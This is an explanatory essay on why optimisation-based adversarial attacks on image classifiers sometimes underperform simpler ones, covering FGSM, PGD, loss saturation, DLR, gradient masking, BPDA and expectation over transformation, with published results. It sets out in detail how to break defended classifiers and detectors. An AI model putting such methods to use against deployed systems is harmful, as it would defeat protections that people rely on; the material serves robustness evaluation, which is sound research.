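# Why optimisation-based attacks on neural networks are not always stronger than the attacks they are meant to improve on

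## Adversarial attacks and why optimisation is expected to win

An adversarial attack on a neural network searches for a small change to an input that makes the network give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The attacker takes a picture that the network labels correctly and looks for changes to its pixel values that a person would barely notice but that change the label. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure defences. When an attack they consider strong finds few pictures that fool a network, they conclude that the network is robust, though a stronger attack might have found more.

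Attacks differ widely in how much information about the network they use and how much computation they need. A fast attack computes one gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the network's error grows fastest, and takes a single step in that direction. An optimisation-based attack takes many steps and computes a new gradient at each. Other attacks don't use the network's internals. They try random changes or reuse images that fooled another network. The many-step attack with full access to the network should find the most adversarial examples, and it usually does. Sometimes it finds fewer than one of the other attacks, which makes the defence look more robust than it is.

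In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested an Inception v3 network, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, that an earlier team had trained to withstand single-step attacks. The network mislabelled 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of images altered by a single-step attack with full access to its weights. Tramèr and colleagues then computed the same attack on a different network, Inception v4, and fed the resulting images to the defended one. It mislabelled 36.3% of them, more than under the first attack, even though the second attack did not use its weights.

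On the defended network, two gradient steps were also unexpectedly weaker than a random jump followed by one gradient step, causing 58.3% error rather than 64.8% under the same limit on the total change. On an ordinary Inception v3, the two gradient steps caused more error, 86.3% against 80.0%, as they did on the other three networks in the comparison. The earlier team had concluded that its network should also resist attackers without access to it, but the transferred pictures still fooled it.

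### What counts as an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Capability is usually expressed as a single number, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input.

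If a model correctly classifies an input x as y, an adversarial example is a valid input x′ within distance ε of x that the model assigns to a different class. The limit ε is called the attacker's budget, and the distance is usually measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The budget has to be small for the attack to be a meaningful test of the model. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

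Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Tramèr and colleagues report error instead, so their 58.3% error is 41.7% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness because an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that this bound may be useless if the attacks used to compute it are weak and fail often.

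*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how far the bound can move. It reports three attacks on the same defended network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy was 95.6% under a single-step attack, 93.2% under a forty-step attack, and 89.3% under an attack that took a hundred steps from each of twenty starting points.

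### From one gradient step to many

The single-step attack in that comparison is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and each pixel then moves by the full ε in its own direction.

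Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula from linear models. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a change η to the picture shifts the score by w·η, where w is the list of weights. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker achieves it by moving each pixel by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight. FGSM therefore finds the best attack on a linear model, and further steps could not improve it. On a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They conjectured that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and on one MNIST network FGSM produced 89.4% error.

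But a deep network is linear only roughly. Its gradient changes as the picture moves, and a direction that is good at the starting point may be a poor one by the time the budget runs out. This is the practical case for optimisation: take a small step, compute the gradient again, correct course. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this with the update

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

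where α is the step size, normally smaller than ε, and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. Under ℓ∞ the projection just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range. The search can start at the clean input or at a random point inside the budget; Mądry and colleagues prefer the random start. If one pictures the loss as height above the region of allowed changes, the result is a landscape, the loss surface, and PGD is a climber on it who can only feel the slope underfoot.

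Mądry and colleagues tested a defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that attacks with more optimisation steps lowered accuracy further, as expected. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) similarly argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the choice of optimiser matters far less than using an iterative, optimisation-based method at all.

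Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. PGD holds the budget fixed and pushes the loss as high as it can; their attack looks for the smallest change that works. It solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where x + δ must be a valid image

in which δ is the change and f is a misclassification term. For a target label t, their preferred version is

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts scores into probabilities. The term measures how far the target class trails the leading rival, and it falls to zero once the target has caught up. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two parts. If c is too small, the search never leaves the original label. If it is too large, the search rushes to a misclassification and neglects the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds.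 When they compared versions of f, they spent 20 rounds of binary search on c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps in every round.

The result of a fixed-budget attack is the number of inputs it broke at a given ε. An attack that seeks the smallest change should eventually break every input if nothing caps the change, so the average or median size of the change is more informative than the success rate. To convert between the two kinds of result, evaluators can count the smallest changes that fall below ε, or rerun the fixed-budget attack at different budgets to find the lowest one that works for each input.

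Several other methods recur in evaluations:

- Random search draws changes within the budget at random and keeps any that the network mislabels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect little from plain noise: its expected dot product with any fixed direction is zero, so most of it does nothing to the score.
- Gradient-free attacks, of which random search is the simplest, use only the model's outputs. Some estimate the gradient from small changes in the reported confidence, and others need only the final label.
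- A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and tries them on another, the target.
- APGD is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself during the run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two APGD variants with another white-box attack and a gradient-free one, and named the package AutoAttack.

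An adaptive attack is an attack tailored to the particular defence under test. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The defended Inception network above was trained on single-step examples, and the defended networks of Mądry and colleagues were trained on PGD examples.

### The inclusion argument

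Optimisation is expected to win partly because of its good results and partly as a matter of logic. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, because someone who has the weights can ignore them and still query the network, draw random noise, or train a surrogate and transfer attacks from it. The best attack available with full access is therefore at least as good as the best attack available without it.

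FGSM is also a special case of PGD, so PGD at its best setting cannot do worse. If PGD takes a single step of size ε from the clean input, its update is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), which is the FGSM update. The projection only has to keep pixels in the valid range, because a step of size ε ends exactly on the edge of the allowed region. The same argument applies to budgets, since every change within ε is also within 2ε, and to goals, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

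Athalye and colleagues used this reasoning in 2018 to spot defences that only obstruct the attack. Carlini turned it into checks for evaluators in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), a web post he has since marked as out of date. Carlini and colleagues kept both checks in the 2019 guide. They call iterative attacks "strictly more powerful" than single-step ones and white-box attacks a "strict super-set" of black-box ones, and they expect results to reflect this.

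The word "strictly" is slightly too strong. A white-box attacker has strictly more options, but more options guarantee only a result that is at least as good. On a linear model, FGSM already reaches the maximum, so even a thousand steps of PGD can at best match it.

A bigger gap lies between what an attacker could do and what a researcher actually did. The word "attack" can mean everything the threat model allows an attacker with given knowledge and a given budget to do. It can also mean a family of methods such as PGD, with every choice of step size, step count, starting point and loss, or a single run in which a researcher fixed those choices, used a particular implementation and got a number. A threat model that includes another is at least as strong, and the best setting of PGD is at least as strong as FGSM, which is one of PGD's settings. This reasoning does not rank individual runs,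 which are what papers report.

A made-up example with a single pixel shows how a PGD run can fail where FGSM succeeds. Suppose the budget lets the pixel rise from 0 to 1. The loss increases until 0.3, dips, and increases again to a point near 1 where the model errs. The loss slopes upward at 0, so FGSM moves the pixel the whole distance and reaches the error. PGD with a step of 0.1 reaches 0.3, where the loss is lower on both sides, and stays near there however many steps it takes. With a step of 1 it would have succeeded immediately, so the PGD family contains a setting that works, but this run did not use it.

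The same distinction shows why the Inception results are not paradoxical, though it does not explain them. The attack that beat two gradient steps was a random jump followed by one gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as a single-step variant of PGD, so one member of the family beat another. The white-box attacker who did worse than the transferred images could also have transferred images, but had used a weaker attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had recorded a slight effect of this kind in 2014. After adversarial training, their MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples computed on the network itself and 19.6% of those transferred from the untrained original. Why a network's own gradient should be a worse guide than another network's is a separate question, usually discussed as gradient masking.

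Carlini and colleagues note that an untargeted attack is easier in theory, but in practice an attacker may do better by running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn. Many untargeted implementations lower the correct class's score, while targeted ones raise another class's score, and the two searches can end at different inputs.

Often neither attack is a special case of the other, so inclusion can't show which is stronger. Carlini and Wagner described their attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. But in their own results for CIFAR under ℓ∞, with the easiest target class for each image, their attack needed an average change of 0.0092, while the simpler iterative gradient sign method, a forerunner of PGD, needed 0.0078. Both succeeded on every image, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took about ten times as long. The exception is small, since their attack did better in the other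 five ℓ∞ comparisons on CIFAR and MNIST. Taking more steps doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps using Carlini and Wagner's loss left 46.8% robust accuracy, while 20 steps of ordinary PGD left 45.8%.

Attack runs often fall short of what was possible. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The original evaluations had therefore missed adversarial examples, though better-tuned PGD might not have been enough to find them, because AutoAttack also includes other attacks.

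An evaluator can make the guarantee hold for real runs by running both attacks and counting an input as broken if either one breaks it. The combination breaks at least as many inputs as the stronger attack alone. This is a reason to use ensembles such as AutoAttack, although running both attacks requires the sum of their computation.

The expected order also does not prove that an attack did well, because PGD can beat FGSM and still fall far short of the best it could do. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports on four defences whose robustness had been overestimated, even though comparisons of one-step with iterative attacks, and of black-box with white-box attacks, showed no sign of a problem.

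### What "stronger" means

A useful definition of attack strength has to refer to results, because those are what papers report. One attack is stronger than another on a given model if, under the same threat model, it finds adversarial examples for more of the test inputs or finds ones with smaller perturbations. The comparison also requires stating how much compute each attack used.

"The same threat model" means the same budget, norm and goal, but not necessarily the same information. An attacker with full access can run either a transfer attack or white-box PGD, so it is fair to compare the two as attempts by that attacker. The definition also ignores how high the loss gets. Attacks maximise a loss because they cannot maximise misclassification directly, and raising the loss on inputs that are already misclassified does not make the attack succeed on any more of them.

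Compute is best counted in gradient calculations or, for gradient-free attacks, in queries to the model. FGSM needs one gradient calculation per input, while PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points needs 2,000. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tight compute limit rarely justifies a weak evaluation. Reporting compute also helps readers tell whether an advantage came from a better method or from more work. However, Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations. They found that the loss under standard PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps do not lead to better results.

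Which attack is strongest also depends on the model. The guide that describes iterative attacks as strictly more powerful also states that "there is no universally strongest attack", because each one makes assumptions about the model and may do much worse where they fail. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what iterative attacks can do in principle and the second is about particular algorithms in use. Croce and Hein's own comparison supports the second. With the usual cross-entropy loss and the same number of iterations, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 defended models, but at least one version of plain PGD did as well or better on the other 11.

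## When the loss function misleads the attack

An attacker wants a wrong label, but a gradient search can't follow the label itself. The label stays the same under almost every small change to a picture and then switches abruptly, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Attacks instead maximise a loss that varies smoothly and should grow as the network comes closer to an error. This can fail in two ways that more steps don't fix: the loss can be higher at a picture the network still gets right than at one it gets wrong, or it can become so flat that the computer records its gradient as zero.

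### Three losses

Most attacks on image classifiers use one of three losses, all of which are functions of the logits z₁, z₂, …, the network's raw scores for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss and the one that PGD normally maximises:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy loss grows whenever the correct class y loses probability, regardless of which classes gain it. Suppose the network gives one picture a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others. It classifies this picture correctly, with a loss of 0.92. It gives a second picture 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a single rival. It misclassifies this one, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first picture, even though the network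 still classifies it correctly.

The margin loss avoids this mismatch:

margin = max_(i≠y) zᵢ − z_y

This is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's misclassification term. It is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input.

Croce and Hein proposed the third, the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

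DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

The numerator is the margin again, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 makes the margin a thousand times larger but changes neither the labels nor DLR. When the network classifies a picture correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0. The formula uses the third-highest logit because with the second-highest it would equal −1 for every correctly classified picture. DLR increases when the runner-up rises to the level of the correct class while the third class stays behind, which favours a change of label.

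### How cross-entropy saturates

Two classes are enough to show the problem. Let g be the logit gap, the correct class's score minus the wrong class's. The wrong class then has probability

p_w = 1 / (1 + e^g) ≈ e^(−g) when g is large.

The gradient of the margin with respect to the picture is −∇g. The gradient of cross-entropy is −p_w ∇g, which has the same direction but is multiplied by p_w, which is about e^(−g). This factor is about 0.007 at a gap of 5, 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20, and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at 100. The margin's gradient has no such factor, however confident the network is.

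In exact arithmetic the shrinkage would not hurt PGD under ℓ∞, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which shrinking doesn't change. With two classes the losses also rank all pictures identically, since cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap, and rises whenever g falls. But an attack that moves in proportion to the raw gradient hardly moves at a gap of 20.

Rounding can stall PGD. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest full-precision number is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The factor e^(−g) reaches that size at a gap of roughly 87. Subnormal numbers, which have fewer accurate digits, extend the range to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or a gap of about 103, but some hardware and software replace them with zero. At any gap above about 17, p_y already rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes 1 − p_y gets zero and loses the part of the gradient that lowers the correct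 class's score. Once the whole gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD stops changing the input.

A large gap between logits does not necessarily mean that the network is robust, because rescaling the logits changes the gap without changing the predicted labels. Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Division alone made the measured robustness much more accurate.

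In their full evaluation of the same network, accuracy on clean pictures was 81.30%. PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 78.94% in all six versions they tried, which combined three step sizes with and without momentum. With the margin loss, the best of the six reduced it to 40.21%. Square Attack, a gradient-free random search, reduced it to 47.99%. A comparison with only the cross-entropy attacks would have shown random search beating optimisation by about 31 percentage points because of the choice of loss.

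The table gives more results from this evaluation, for networks by Mądry and colleagues, by Wang and Zhang (2019) and by Pang and colleagues (2020), who had proposed a replacement for cross-entropy in training. Each entry is the lowest robust accuracy that any of the six PGD versions reached with that loss, using 100 steps and five restarts.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
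|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.21% | 44.45% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 85.67% | 0.47% | 0.47% |
| Wang and Zhang, the less robust of two | 92.82% | 61.03% | 56.71% | 35.15% |

Cross-entropy was slightly the best of the three losses on the network of Mądry and colleagues, but on the network of Pang and colleagues it made a defence with almost no robustness look nearly unbreakable. DLR was far ahead of the margin loss on Wang and Zhang's network but about four points behind it on the network of Atzmon and colleagues. Across the 43 networks in the comparison, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein therefore describe DLR as more stable rather than better on every network.

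They also wrote a targeted version of DLR, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class above the correct one, and ran it against nine target classes in turn. It reduced robust accuracy further than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was 35.93% against 48.41%. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs per picture and the untargeted one had five. On MNIST the targeted version was usually slightly worse.

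### Defensive distillation and two detectors

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-evaluated seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. They repeated each original attack, then ran APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, and finally ran an attack they had repaired by hand. They used 100 test pictures per defence, so one percentage point is one picture.

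Defensive distillation, by Papernot and colleagues, trains one network to imitate another in a way that saturates the last layer. On an MNIST network of this kind, cross-entropy failed as the arithmetic predicts, and DLR did not. PGD with cross-entropy left 95% robust accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy left 99%, even though APGD adjusts its own step size, because no step size helps when the direction is zero. APGD with DLR, which works on the logits, left 0%. Pintor and colleagues then repaired the original PGD by making it use the logits in place of the softmax probabilities, and it left 1%. (They give the budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another, which matters little for a result this lopsided.)

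This result and the ones above might suggest always using DLR. In Croce and Hein's main evaluation, APGD with targeted DLR was never as much as 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while APGD with cross-entropy fell behind by up to 89. But two defences that try to detect and reject adversarial examples reverse the order:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
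|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength", by Yu and colleagues, adds several detectors to an ordinary network. An attack must then change the label and get the picture past the detectors. Pintor and colleagues tested only one of the detectors, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They report that the DLR attack could not avoid rejection, but do not say why.

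The formula suggests a reason. If the network already mislabels a picture, with a logit of 2 for the wrong class and 0 for both the correct class and a third class, DLR equals 1. Raising the wrong class's logit to 20 leaves DLR at 1, but raises the margin from 2 to 20 and cross-entropy from about 2.2 to 20. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore keeps moving the picture deeper into the wrong class after the label has changed, while one that maximises DLR gains nothing by doing so. The defence measures how much the network's decision changes in the neighbourhood of a picture. A picture that has only just crossed into the wrong class may easily cross back, which a detector of this kind could notice. Croce and Hein make a related point about networks with random components, where lowering the network's confidence in the correct class helps because a bare misclassification may not last.

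The DLR loss fails against Deep Neural Rejection, a defence by Sotgiu and colleagues, for a different reason, which Pintor and colleagues found by inspecting the outputs. The defence attaches extra classifiers to the network's inner layers and adds a rejection class. These classifiers score a picture by its similarity to training examples, so a picture unlike any of them gets low, nearly equal scores for every class. DLR divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which is then almost zero, and the loss saturates. The division protects DLR against very large logits but makes it fragile when the logits hardly differ. Cross-entropy has no such division, and its gradient shrinks only when one class is far ahead, so it works well when the scores are nearly equal.

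With only 100 pictures, the differences between 1%, 2% and 3% in the table are too small to be meaningful. The gap of 65 pictures on the first detector is far too large to be chance, and the gap of 18 on the second is also hard to dismiss as chance. On six other published defences, most of them adversarially trained, the two losses gave results within five points of each other. DLR gave the lower result on three, cross-entropy on two, and they tied on one.

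### Networks that read ballots

Saturation can occur without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a United States ballot. This is an easy two-class task, and the networks became extremely confident. Cross-entropy training encourages such confidence because the loss keeps falling as the logit gap widens, even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

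One training set contained only blank and filled bubbles. A second added artificial marks, called swatches, that lie close to the boundary between a mark and a blank. The researchers attacked a small residual network, ResNet-20, trained on each set. They raised the budget as far as 255/255, where the attacker may turn any picture into any other, including a picture of the opposite class. A competent attack at that budget should leave 0% robust accuracy. The results at 32/255 and at the unlimited budget were:

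| Attack and loss | Bubbles only, 32/255 | Bubbles only, 255/255 | With swatches, 32/255 | With swatches, 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 92.4% | 0% | 65.2% | 48.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| MIM (iterative attack with momentum), cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| APGD, two-class DLR | 92.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

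With cross-entropy, none of the iterative attacks reduced robust accuracy to 0% on either network. On the network trained only on bubbles, they caused no errors, while FGSM made the network misclassify every image. On the other network, PGD beat FGSM, but APGD did worse than both at the unlimited budget. APGD also got worse as its budget grew, with robust accuracy rising from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. One possible cause is that APGD's first step is twice the budget, so a larger budget may move the image into a region where the gradient is zero.

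Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to the last layer. They compared two similar-looking swatches, both of which count as marks. For one, the ResNet-20 gave logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of about 37, and a usable gradient remained. For the other, it gave 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of about 98, and the gradient was zero. They attribute the zero to 32-bit underflow. By the arithmetic above, the wrong class's probability would be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. This is in the subnormal range, so it becomes zero only if the system discards subnormals or a later multiplication shrinks it further. They add that a faster, less precise number format, which PyTorch uses by default for some operations on Nvidia hardware, can make zeros more common. Starting from a random point does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

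FGSM's success on the bubble-only network is harder to explain. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, the researchers found that the network's gradient was zero at the first step of PGD for every picture. With those gradients, FGSM would have left each picture unchanged. Instead, it fooled the network on all of them at the unlimited budget, and its results at smaller budgets almost match those of APGD with DLR. The FGSM run evidently had usable gradients, perhaps because its code computed them differently, but the paper does not discuss this. The result is therefore poor evidence that one step is better than many on such a network, though it does show that the iterative attacks missed adversarial examples, since these must exist when the budget is unlimited.

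Mahmood and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the loss. DLR needs a third class, so they kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss. With this loss, APGD reduced accuracy to 0% at the unlimited budget on every network they tested. On the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, it reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget, 4/255, where APGD with cross-entropy had left it at 16.8%.

The link between zero gradients and failed attacks is clearest in a simpler convolutional network. When trained only on bubbles, this network gave zero gradients at the first step for all 500 filled bubbles in the test and none of the 500 blank ones. APGD with cross-entropy left exactly 50% robust accuracy at the unlimited budget, as expected if it broke all the blank bubbles and none of the filled ones. The choice of loss made almost no difference at most budgets for the linear classifier and the two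 transformer networks in the study.

### Losses with several terms

Detectors tempt evaluators to build longer losses, with one term for the wrong label and another for each test the picture must pass. Such a sum can be highest where the attack fails. Suppose an attack adds the margin to a detector term that is positive when the picture passes, and compares three pictures:

| Picture | Margin | Detector term | Outcome |
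|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | mislabelled, but rejected |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | mislabelled and accepted |
| C | −1 | 1 | accepted, but labelled correctly |

Only B succeeds, but the plain sum is 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the attack ranks A first. No weight on the detector term puts B first, because B scores higher than A only when the weight is above 1.73 and higher than C only when it is below 1.22. Taking the smaller of the two terms instead of their sum would put B first, but the attack would then improve only one term at a time and could undo its progress on the other.

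Added terms also interfere with the direction of each step. If the detector term's gradient at some pixel is ten times the margin term's and has the opposite sign, a sign-based attack moves that pixel as though the margin term were absent. Each added term also needs a weight to be tuned and is another place where a gradient can saturate. When an attack using a loss with many terms fails, the evaluator has to work out which part failed before concluding anything about the defence.

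The first detector above shows why it is worth checking the basic attack before adding terms to its loss. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined the same defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a re-evaluation of thirteen defences whose robustness had again been overestimated after the 2019 guide appeared. According to Pintor and colleagues, the defence's original evaluation used a custom version of PGD that left out the sign operation, so its steps shrank with the gradient until they were too small to make progress. They restored the sign operation and raised the number of steps from 50 to 100, and robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%. Fixing the basic attack was enough to break the single detector they tested, but getting past all of the defence's detectors at once is harder and may still require a loss that takes each of them into account.

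## When the gradient gives no useful direction

Changing the loss helps when the gradient disappears in the last step of the calculation, but not when something between the pixels and the logits has already made it zero, random or wrong. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for models that lack useful gradients for finding adversarial examples. These examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by searching in another way. Saturated losses are one form of masking. A search can also fail without masking, by following correct gradients to a poor maximum.

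Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that results from a defence's design rather than from training. They studied nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly under the threat models of the original papers. One of the six was a detection method that its developers had not proposed as a defence. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the researchers could not disprove the original claims about them.

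### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, usually because part of the defence is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative there is zero. At 0.7 an entry jumps from zero to one, so no derivative exists. Programs compute a network's gradient by multiplying the derivatives of its successive layers, so a zero at this layer makes the whole gradient zero, whatever the later layers contribute.

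A stochastic gradient depends on random choices that the defence makes each time it runs. Xie and colleagues' defence resizes each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 pixels, with the picture placed at a random position. A gradient computed for one size and position may be a poor guide to the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model, which is a network that estimates how probable a picture is. Before classification, PixelDefend alters the picture pixel by pixel to make it more probable, which should remove adversarial changes. An attacker who differentiates through this loop has to multiply many derivatives together. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000.

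### A substitute on the backward pass

Many of these defences have the form f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step such as JPEG compression and f is an ordinary classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

where J contains the derivatives of g's outputs with respect to its inputs. If g is a step function, J is zero, and so is the product, however informative the second factor is. Athalye and colleagues keep the second factor and replace the first. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

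The attacker first runs the picture through the real defence g and the real classifier. In the backward pass, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at g(x), but replaces the derivative of g with that of a smooth function that resembles g. Preprocessing is supposed to leave a picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x and the identity function often works as the substitute. Its derivative is 1, so the attacker applies the gradient found at g(x) directly to x. Thermometer encoding looks nothing like its input, so the researchers replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp that rises with the pixel value.

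BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, and it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Keeping the real defence in place on the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack had no effect on PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding, probably because it was optimising against a model that no longer contained the defence.

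Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, using an iterative attack they had designed for the encoding. Their own results suggested that this figure was too high, since examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%. The same adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used to generate the training examples.

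The identity substitute also worked against PixelDefend, because it avoids differentiating through the long loop. Robust accuracy fell to 9%, from the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, which replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest picture that a generative network G can produce. For this type of defence, Athalye and colleagues recommend a change of variable, in which the attacker searches over the generator's input z for a picture G(z) that is close to the original digit and that the classifier mislabels. A perfect version of the defence would return such a picture unchanged, since the generator can produce it, and robust accuracy would be 0%. The actual defence finds the nearest picture only approximately, and its errors disrupt the attack. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which succeeded on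 45% of the digits.

### Averaging over randomness

Against a randomised defence, an attacker can't know which random choices the next run will use, so the sensible aim is to raise the average loss over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

Here t is the random transformation, L(t(x)) is the loss after applying it to x, and t₁ to t_k are k fresh random draws of t. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

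Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 1, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. One draw has the correct sign about 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 1, so it has the correct sign about 84% of the time.

Stochastic activation pruning, a defence by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off randomly chosen neurons. They had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of an iterative attack and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. They also had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode.

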